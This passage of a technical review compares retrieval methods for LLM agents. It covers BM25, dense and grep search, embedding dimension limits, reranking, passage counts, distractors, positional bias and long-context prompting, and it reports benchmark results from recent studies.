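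Every agent used a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. The researchers changed only the retriever behind the tool, using either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with dense retriever (%) | Searches per question with BM25 | Searches with dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
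| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All five models did better with the dense retriever, and four of them also searched less. But the model made a bigger difference than the retriever. With the same dense retriever, accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 70.1% across the models. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question, so a better retriever could do little to help it.

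Chen and colleagues also gave the models all the supporting documents for each question, with no searching. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. GPT-4.1 could therefore usually answer correctly when given the evidence, and most of its errors in the main test came from not finding it. Even a perfect retriever might not prevent all of those errors, because the agent also has to write good queries.

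Dense retrieval's advantage shrank in a larger corpus. When the researchers added about 9.7 million general web pages, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever. These are low scores from a weak agent, but they suggest the size of the gap depends on the corpus.

### Newer results on the same benchmark

The models in that table date from 2025, and scores have risen a great deal since. Vuong and colleagues reached 94.9% with GPT-5.4, a dense retriever and a reranker, which is higher than GPT-4.1 scored when given the supporting documents. In two other harnesses that searched the same index, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and 91.5%. The software around the model and the retriever can therefore change the score by about ten points.

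Larger collections remain difficult. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% of 232 questions about a collection of 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% of 57 questions about a collection of 553 million web documents. The three tests use different questions, so collection size may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

BM25 has also done much better than it did in 2025. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) changed its settings and had each search fetch up to 1,000 documents instead of five. The agent saw excerpts from the top five and could page through the rest or open a document. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.3% in the 2025 set-up to 74.6%, compared with 73.0% for the dense retriever in 2025. (Hsu and colleagues regraded the 2025 answers with a newer model, so these baselines are higher than those in the table.) The cost of the whole test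 fell from about $400 to $95. With GPT-5.5, the BM25 agent scored 83.1%.

This shows that changes to the settings and tools can make up for a weaker retriever. It doesn't show that BM25 is as good as dense retrieval, because the dense retriever was never tested with the deeper rankings or the reading tools. The share of supporting documents that the agent looked at rose only from 61.7% to 62.7%, so much of the gain may have come from reading past the first 512 tokens.

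### Why BM25 struggled with long documents

*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) traced BM25's earlier poor performance to the way it handled long documents. The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B.

Long documents match more queries by chance because they contain more words. BM25 compensates with length normalisation, which reduces the score of a repeated word in a long document. In the formula given earlier, b controls the strength of this reduction, and k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score.

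Chen and colleagues had used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which suit short passages. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 5,200 words and vary widely in length. Suppose one document has 1,000 words and uses a query word once, and another has 52,000 words and uses it ten times. The word is about five times as frequent in the short document, but the long document scores higher (the figures leave out the word's rarity, which is the same for both):

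| Setting | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| k₁ = 10, b = 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

With b at 1, the score depends only on how frequent the word is relative to the document's length, so the short document wins.

Meng and colleagues corrected the problem in several ways. These are GPT-OSS-20B's scores:

| Search method | Text in the index | Correct (%) |
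|---|---|---|
| BM25, original settings | Full documents | 25.9 |
| BM25, k₁ = 10 and b = 1 | Full documents | 50.6 |
| BM25, original settings | First 512 tokens of each document | 51.3 |
| BM25, original settings | Passages of up to 250 words | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Documents (first 4,096 tokens) | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Passages of up to 250 words | 41.7 |

Indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document nearly doubled BM25's accuracy and put it ahead of the dense retriever. Truncation makes documents similar in length, so length normalisation matters much less. It may also have helped because the agent was shown only those 512 tokens. With full documents indexed, BM25 can match a word on page 40, but the agent still receives only the first page, which may not show why the document is relevant.

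The researchers chose k₁ = 10 and b = 1 by testing settings on the benchmark's own questions, which favours BM25. The other two corrected versions kept the original settings, so they avoid this problem.

BM25 also benefits from the way agents write queries. One of GPT-OSS-20B's queries about a football match was `"90+7" attendance 61700`, which is more like a keyword search than a question. Many dense retrievers are trained on questions in ordinary language. When Meng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the queries as questions, the dense retriever's performance improved significantly.

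The ranking of methods changed somewhat with a second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash. On passages, BM25 scored 44.5%, well ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 35.7% but slightly behind SPLADE at 46.6% and ColBERT at 46.4%. SPLADE uses a neural network to choose and weight the keywords for each text, and ColBERT stores one embedding per token instead of one per passage. Both agents are fairly small, and their results come from a single benchmark, so they are better evidence that the 2025 comparison was unfair to BM25 than that BM25 is generally the best choice.

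Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 34.6% when Chen and colleagues tested it. Meng and colleagues repeated the test and got 42.1%, a difference they attribute to a newer version of the program that runs the model.

### Exact-text search in chat histories

Exact-text search with a tool such as grep is even simpler than BM25, since it does not use word rarity to estimate relevance. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared it with dense retrieval on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what preference the user had mentioned or how much time had passed between two events. They tested five models, each in two harnesses.

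When the tool put its results directly into the model's context, exact-text search beat dense retrieval in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. But the harness often mattered as much as the search method. With exact-text search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness, Chronos, and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. When the tool instead saved its results to a file for the model to open, dense retrieval did better in five of the ten combinations. With this change, GPT-5.4's score using exact-text search in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

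The paper's second experiment undermines its main result. It includes a setting that should match the first experiment, with the full chat history and results delivered directly, but some scores are very different:

| Model and harness | First experiment: exact text / dense (%) | Second experiment: exact text / dense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos | 93.1 / 83.6 | 89.7 / 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 76.7 / 75.0 | 94.0 / 72.4 |
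| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 81.9 / 75.0 | 78.5 / 89.7 |

Dense retrieval did better in two of these three cases the second time. Sen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Chronos also gave the model 15 dense search results before it began, so its "exact-text" runs combined exact-text and dense search.

The results may not apply to other kinds of text. Answers in chat histories are often exact strings such as dates and names. Sen and colleagues say that dense retrieval may do better when the evidence is paraphrased, as in scientific writing. Each history was also small, with 39 to 66 conversations, so an agent could easily try many strings.

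### Searching a large corpus without an index

Li and colleagues tested command-line search on a much larger collection, BrowseComp-Plus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as its search tool and 80.0% when it searched the files directly with programs such as grep. The cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Only the direct-search version ran in Claude Code, so some of the gain may come from the harness.

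The command-line agent correctly answered 176 questions that the other agent got wrong. In 142 of these, the other agent had found at least one of the documents containing the answer. The command line therefore seems to have helped mostly after the agent found a useful document, when it could search the text for a name or date and then look for the same string elsewhere. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions, the command-line agent found a smaller share of the documents containing the answer than the agent with the dense retriever (28% against 57% on average) but answered more questions correctly (73% against 45%).

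This method scales badly. On a 100-question sample, doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents raised tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls. In a larger collection, any string the agent searches for appears in many more irrelevant documents. Companies with millions of documents will probably still need an index to narrow the search.

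Li and colleagues report an even larger gain on multi-hop and other factual questions, from 52.3% to 83.0%. But they compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a 14-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence about the search method.

### Searching code

The evidence on searching code depends on the task. Exact-text search should suit programmers, who often know the exact name of what they are looking for. In the study described earlier, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues asked 720 questions about 15 Python projects, and the agent with a vector index beat the one that explored files through a subagent. The index led with all four models, by between 5.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 49.6 points (Gemini 3 Flash). It also led on 14 of the 15 projects, although its lead tended to be smaller on larger ones.

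They also cite *SWE-Explore*, a study in which agents were better at finding the lines of code relevant to a later fix when they explored the files than when they used a search index. Explaining how a project works may require finding related code with different wording, while fixing a bug often starts with an error message or function name that the agent can search for exactly. This could explain why the results differ, but so could the subagent's poor handoffs.

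### The limit on single-vector embeddings

A dense retriever usually stores one embedding per document, and the number of dimensions in the embeddings limits which documents it can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric argument in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

Suppose a retriever embeds text in only two dimensions and has four documents, each describing what one person likes. Most retrievers scale their embeddings to the same length, so we can place the documents on a circle, in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan. A question is also a point on the circle, and the retriever returns the two nearest documents, which are always neighbours. If the answer to "Who likes apples?" is Ann and Cara, the retriever can't return both their documents, because Ben lies between them on one side and Dan on the other. It can return only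 four of the six possible pairs. With three dimensions, we can put the documents at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the retriever can return all six pairs.

Weller and colleagues generalise this to n documents, k of which the retriever should return. They require a clear gap in scores, so every wanted document must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. The argument then goes as follows:

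1. Take two different sets of k documents. The first contains some document A that the second lacks, and the second contains some document B that the first lacks.
2. The query for the first set must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the query for the second must score B above A by at least 2γ.
3. One embedding cannot do both, and the two queries' embeddings turn out to be at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query's embedding. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ.
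5. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. The larger ball therefore has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ small ones.

Each possible set needs its own ball, so the number of sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ. Solving for d gives

d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, at least 425 to return every possible set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return every possible set of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

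These figures are minimums, and the number needed in practice is higher. Weller and colleagues also tried to find the best possible embeddings by adjusting their values directly, without any text or language model. For all pairs of 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions, but they needed more than 18. Extending the trend, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs of about 4 million documents.

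The number of dimensions an embedding needs depends heavily on the required gap in scores. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) connects the problem to neighborly polytopes, shapes in which any group of up to k corners can be separated from the rest. Such shapes exist in 2k dimensions for any number of corners, so four dimensions are enough to return every pair from a collection of any size, provided the gaps in scores can be as small as you like. Real systems need a noticeable gap because they round their numbers to save space and because a question's embedding is never exactly right. The paper also proves that if embeddings separate every set of k documents by a clear gap, they can separate smaller sets too.

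### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a simple dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Each of its 50,000 documents names a person and lists things they like, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing. Every question has two correct documents, which always come from the same group of 46. That group can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions use nearly all of them.

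The best single-vector models found less than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect because the questions and the documents use the same words. In a smaller version of the test with only 46 documents, the best embedding model put less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

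BM25's success depended on the shared wording. When the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3-Embedding's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

The geometric limit does not explain most of these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, and the models they tested had 1,024 to 4,096. Training on similar examples raised recall at 10 only from near zero to at most 2.8%. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also concluded that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT. It reports that dense retrievers on realistic benchmarks often do far worse than their document embeddings would allow, so the weak point may be learning to embed the questions.

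The theorem matters most to designers when questions can combine arbitrary conditions and need many documents. One existing dataset includes such a question, "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels." An agent could get around the limit by searching for each condition separately. For ordinary questions with one or two relevant passages, LIMIT is more useful as a warning that a retriever with high benchmark scores may still fail on a very easy task.

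### Splitting documents into passages

Meng and colleagues also split the BrowseComp-Plus documents into 2.8 million passages of up to 250 words and tested five retrievers with GPT-OSS-20B. Splitting raised accuracy by about four points with SPLADE, ColBERT and another dense retriever, and by far more with BM25. It made almost no difference with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was trained on much longer texts.

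Passages take up less of the context than the beginnings of documents, so the agent could search more before running out of space. With SPLADE, it finished 98% of the questions when it received passages and 82% when it received the beginnings of documents. Splitting documents into passages also lets the search tool return text from anywhere in a document.

An agent that can open full documents may not need them split into passages. With a tool for opening documents, GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.9% using SPLADE on whole documents and 51.6% on passages. GLM-4.7-Flash, which has a longer context, scored 52.5% on whole documents and 46.6% on passages. Adding the same tool to passage search with BM25 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 57.2% to 54.2%. Splitting therefore seems most useful when the model's context is short or the agent can't open documents.

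### Hybrid search

The synonym test shows why it can help to merge the results of keyword and dense search. Their scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the rankings. In its usual form, each document gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each list it appears in, and these scores are added together. This favors documents that both searches find. A document ranked third in both lists gets 0.032, while one ranked first in one list and missing from the other gets 0.016.

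According to Sen and colleagues, 2021 research on non-agentic retrieval found that keyword and dense search often retrieve different relevant documents and that combining them worked better than using either alone. Sen, Chen, Meng and their respective colleagues all tested the two methods separately, so their results don't show how much an agent would gain from a merged ranking. The gain may be smaller for an agent, which can reword its query and search again when the first wording fails.

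### Reranking

Reranking has stronger evidence behind it. Meng and colleagues kept GPT-OSS-20B and the passages unchanged and added monoT5, a reranker with 3 billion parameters, to BM25:

| Results reranked per search | Correct (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 29.9 |
| 20 | 67.4 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 68.9 | 27.6 |

The agent always received the top five passages, so the gain came from choosing better ones. Most of the improvement came from reranking the first 20 results. Reranking also raised the score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 41.7% to 55.9%, but BM25 with a reranker still scored much higher.

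A larger reranker that writes out its reasoning did no better. In one case, it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single phrase and misjudged a passage. Like many of the dense retrievers, it was trained on questions in ordinary language.

Vuong and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, whose accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.8%. Their reranker also picked out the most relevant part of each passage, so the experiment does not separate the effect of better ranking from the effect of shorter results. Reranking also helped in Ferrazzi and colleagues' fixed pipeline, and together these results make a reranker one of the safer additions to a search system.

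### Graph indexes

A graph index stores the links between items as well as their text. For code, it might record which functions each function calls, so that an agent can follow a chain of calls instead of searching for each name.

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared LocAgent, a graph-based agent, with Codex, which searched the text with grep. Both agents had the same model and limits on 274 bug reports and feature requests for Python projects. LocAgent's top five guesses included every function that needed changing on 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% for Codex. The agents also differed in other parts of their design, so the graph may not explain the whole gap.

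The information in a graph can still help if the agent doesn't have to ask for it. In a small trial, Lin and colleagues offered the text-search agent an optional tool for looking up calls, but the agent mostly kept using grep. They then added comments to the code files listing the callers of each function, which the agent saw whenever it opened a file or found a match. This raised the success rate by 2.2 points and saved 1.6 rounds of interaction per task, but increased input tokens by about 10%. It also roughly halved the variation between repeated runs.

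These results may not carry over to ordinary prose. A program can extract the links in code fairly reliably because programming languages have strict rules. To build a graph from reports or news articles, a system usually needs a language model to identify the people, places and relationships, and any mistakes the model makes become part of the index.

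## How many passages should the model be given, and which ones?

Reranking puts better passages at the top of the list, but the designer still has to decide how many of them the model should read. Each extra passage makes it more likely that the prompt contains the evidence. It also adds text that could mislead the model. A formula separates the two effects:

accuracy = P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀

P is the probability that the context (the retrieved text) is sufficient to answer the question. A₁ is the model's accuracy when the context is sufficient, and A₀ is its accuracy when it isn't. A₀ is usually above zero because the model can guess or rely on its parametric memory. With invented but plausible numbers:

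| Passages | P | A₁ | A₀ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.695 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.656 |

Going from 5 passages to 20 makes the context sufficient for another 15% of questions, which adds about 0.11 to accuracy. The longer prompt also lowers A₁ and A₀, which subtracts about 0.09, so accuracy rises by 0.02 overall. Going from 20 passages to 50 adds 0.035 and subtracts 0.074, so accuracy falls by about 0.04.

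If irrelevant text had no effect on the model, A₁ would stay at 0.90 and A₀ at 0.15, and accuracy with 50 passages would be 0.825. The best number of passages therefore depends on the generator as well as the retriever.

### How much evidence extra passages bring in

The first few passages bring in most of the evidence. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) measured how often BM25's results on Natural Questions contained a correct answer. The top passage contained one for 29.7% of questions, the top two for 41.1%, the top four for 52.4% and the top ten for 66.6%. The second passage added 11 points, while the fifth to the tenth added an average of about 2.4 points each.

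The model's answers improved much less. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 20.1% of the questions correctly with one passage and 24.5% with ten. Part of the shortfall came from a badly designed prompt, which later researchers examined. A passage can also contain the words of the answer without answering the question.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test in *Sufficient Context* (2024), which counts a context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A passage explaining that the room was at CERN is sufficient, while one about why 404 errors occur is closely related to the question but insufficient.

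The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it while answering real users. For the same reason, a context can be sufficient but false. A passage that puts room 404 in the wrong laboratory, for example, still supplies a plausible answer.

People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts to check whether a program could apply the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched their labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched them on 81%.

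Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label whether the context was sufficient to answer each question in three datasets. It was sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Raising the limit on the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made a modest difference, and raising it to 10,000 made almost none, probably because MuSiQue supplied only 20 short passages per question and HotpotQA only 5, so there was little more text to add.

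### Wrong answers and refusals

An ideal model would answer correctly when the context is sufficient and otherwise say that it doesn't know, unless it already knows the answer. On the 115 human-labelled pairs, the models fell well short of this. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were correct, declined and wrong:

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
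| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

The context was sufficient for 54.8% of the pairs. With these figures, the formula gives GPT-4o an overall accuracy of about 56% and Claude about 51%, even though Claude did better when the context was sufficient. These are 2024 models, and the two groups contain only 63 and 52 questions, so one question can move a score by up to two points.

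On the three larger datasets, A₀ was much higher. The strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when Gemini had judged the context insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to yes/no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases, the passage supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training, and in some Gemini had misjudged the context. Discarding every context judged insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

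Retrieved text also makes models less willing to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which retrieval had failed, which are probably harder.

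### Answering selectively

Joren and colleagues tried using two signals to decide when a system should decline to answer: the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and a yes/no label for whether the context was sufficient. The label came from FLAMe, a smaller model that costs less to run than Gemini. A simple statistical model combined the signals into a score, and the system declined when the score fell below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right.

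Adding the verdict on sufficiency to the model's confidence raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10% when it answered the same number of questions. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was surest of, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly.

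Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Before this training, the model declined 11.8% of the test questions. The trained versions declined at most 2.2%, and their share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

A system with insufficient context can search again instead of declining to answer, as Google's agentic system does. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 90.1% of 824 multi-hop questions correctly, even though it had to choose among four collections. The system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so the result doesn't show how much checking whether the context was sufficient contributed.

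### Distractors

The content of the extra passages matters more than their number. Passages that are related to the question but don't answer it (distractors) reduce accuracy far more than unrelated text does, and retrievers often rank them highly.

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 the passage that answered each question, placed right before the question, and then added distractors. Accuracy was 56.4% with the answering passage alone, 42.8% with one distractor and 37.8% with 18. They also tried distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained to tell relevant passages from those that only seem relevant. These lowered accuracy at least as much, to 40.7% with one distractor.

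A later study, *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), used newer models and a better prompt. It measured how distracting a passage is by giving the model the question and only that passage, with instructions to decline if the passage doesn't answer the question. The score is the probability that the model answers anyway. The study called a passage with a score above 0.8 a hard distractor.

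Dense retrieval returned at least one hard distractor in the top ten results for more than 60% of questions. Adding a hard distractor to a prompt that also contained the answer lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by six or seven points, depending on the distractor's position.

The better retrievers found more relevant passages and also more harmful distractors, because both resemble the question. Improving the retriever can therefore both raise P and lower A₁. With a reranker, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage leveled off after fewer passages, and lower-ranked passages were mostly irrelevant. The researchers concluded that using more than ten passages was not worthwhile for these factual questions. Multi-hop questions may need more.

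### The claim that random passages help

The 2024 study became better known for the stranger finding that adding passages picked at random from Wikipedia seemed to make answers more accurate. One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The prompt included a passage explaining that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian in a card game, but the model answered "Han Solo". It answered correctly when the prompt also contained passages about a novelist and the version history of Android.

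Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages improved accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 18.7% with four retrieved passages to 25.3% after they added 15 random ones. Reddit posts worked slightly better than Wikipedia passages, and even strings of random words helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text might stop the model from concentrating its attention on too few tokens.

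Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the result and then looked for its cause. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens or write "NO-RES", and the program cut off every answer after 15 tokens. It also omitted the special formatting that chat models expect. The researchers restored the formatting, removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, and allowed 100 tokens. These are the accuracy figures (%) with the answering passage alone and with 14 random passages added:

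| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, with random passages | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, with random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages slightly lowered accuracy for all five models. Llama 3's apparent gain of 53 points came from a formatting failure. When it received only the passage containing the answer, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, which was less common with a longer prompt. Under another revised prompt, only Qwen2.5 still gained from random passages, by about two points.

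Random passages are therefore close to harmless for these models, but there is no good reason to add them. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect, adding about 20 points to Llama 2's score and 27 to Qwen2.5's. When the prompt is poor, it is easy to mistake a problem with the output for an effect of retrieval.

### Does the order of passages matter?

A passage's position in the prompt can affect whether the model uses it. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 on lists of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was at the beginning or end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points.

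The effect is much smaller in current models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the answering document at five positions among 20 and tested 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst positions:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
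| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A two-point gap is only ten questions, so some of these differences may be noise, but most models still did somewhat worse in the middle. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy was nearly the same at every position, but the reasoning took more time and computation.

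This test was easier than real retrieval because the other 19 documents were random, not distractors. In a 2025 study, Cuconasu and colleagues used actual search results and ordered the top five passages in several ways, including the retriever's order, its reverse, a random shuffle, and an order based on the positions each model used best. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no order was significantly better than shuffling for any of the four models. They argue that retrievers rank both relevant passages and hard distractors highly, and that a favoured position increases the influence of both.

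Where the relevant passage appears in the prompt still matters for some models, though the best position varies. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the fact was near the end. *Lost at the End* (2026) found that systems that answer questions about images favoured early passages. *BERAG* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, a recent model that reads images and text, did much better when the right document was among the first four of 20. A designer using a small or image-reading model should therefore test a few orders.

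### Putting every document in the prompt

If a model can read a whole collection at once, it may not need a retriever. In 2020 BART could read only a few hundred words at a time. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 accepted 1.05 million tokens, and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and nano accepted 400,000.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), the usual reference point, compared retrieval with giving the model the whole text, using models such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4. Giving the model the whole text was better by an average of 3.6% to 13.1%, depending on the model, but cost much more. *LaRA* (2025) tested eleven models on 2,326 cases and found that the better method depended on the model, the length of the text, the task and the quality of the retrieval.

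Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, ran a more recent comparison on 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines. GPT-5.4 mini and nano either received passages from a single search or read all three manuals. These are averages over the two models:

| Method | Correct (%) | Input tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 60.8 | 8,569 | $0.0046 |
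| Dense retrieval | 65.4 | 8,399 | $0.0045 |
| All three manuals | 73.1 | 247,754 | $0.1181 |

Giving the model the full manuals was 7.7 percentage points more accurate than dense retrieval but cost 26 times as much, which works out to about $1.50 for each additional correct answer. Of the 324 pairs of answers, 52 were right only with the full manuals and 27 were right only with dense retrieval.

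Even with the full manuals in the prompt, the model was marked wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Some of these marks were errors in the test. The reference answers sometimes relied on information missing from the manuals' text, and the judge marked a model wrong for saying it could not tell.

The experiment may overstate the cost of the long prompt. The reported figure for GPT-5.4 mini, $0.186 per question, is the full price of 248,000 tokens. The manuals always came in the same order, so a provider's discount for repeated text might apply. If repeated text cost a tenth of the full price, the mini model's long prompt would cost about three times as much as retrieval instead of 27 times.

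The experiment may also understate what retrieval can do, because it compared about 8,400 tokens with 248,000 and included no intermediate amount. Giving the model 20,000 tokens of reranked passages might have closed much of the gap.

Users did not wait longer with the full manuals in the prompt. The average response took 4.7 seconds, compared with 5.4 with dense retrieval, and the difference was not statistically significant. Response times did not increase even though, according to the formulas in *Retrieval from Within* (2026), the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, so a prompt 30 times longer would need roughly 900 times as much.

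### When retrieval is still needed

Three manuals fit in a prompt, but most collections that people search are too large. The Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used contain about 2.1 billion words, or roughly 2.8 billion tokens, which is more than 2,500 times GPT-5.5's context window.

Cost matters most when many people ask questions about the same documents. At Hamilton and colleagues' prices, 10,000 questions a month would cost about $45 with dense retrieval and about $1,180 with full manuals. Whether the extra accuracy of full manuals is worth $1,135 a month depends on the consequences of a wrong answer, which can be serious for questions such as how to stop a robot arm.

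The best choice also depends on where the evidence is. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that having the model read everything works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and that retrieval works better when the evidence is in a few places and the retriever finds them. Summarising the main themes of a long report draws on passages throughout it, while a question about one clause in ten thousand contracts may need only a few.

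A long prompt can include today's documents as easily as last year's, so the need for current information is a weaker argument for retrieval than it may seem. But it is difficult to know which documents are new and relevant, and for news or the open web, finding them requires a search.

Access rights are a stronger reason. In a company, only some staff are allowed to read salary records. A retriever can keep documents the user isn't allowed to see from reaching the model. If every document is in one shared prompt, only the model's instructions protect the confidential ones, and a user may be able to get around them. Building a separate prompt for each user solves this, but the program then has to select documents by permission, which is a simple form of retrieval.

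Some systems combine the two methods. Self-Route, from the 2024 comparison, first answers from retrieved passages and reads the full text only if the model reports that the passages don't contain the answer. This saves money on easy questions, but it depends on the model detecting when the passages are insufficient. On Joren and colleagues' human-labelled questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined only half the time when the context was insufficient and gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, which would not trigger a reading of the full text.

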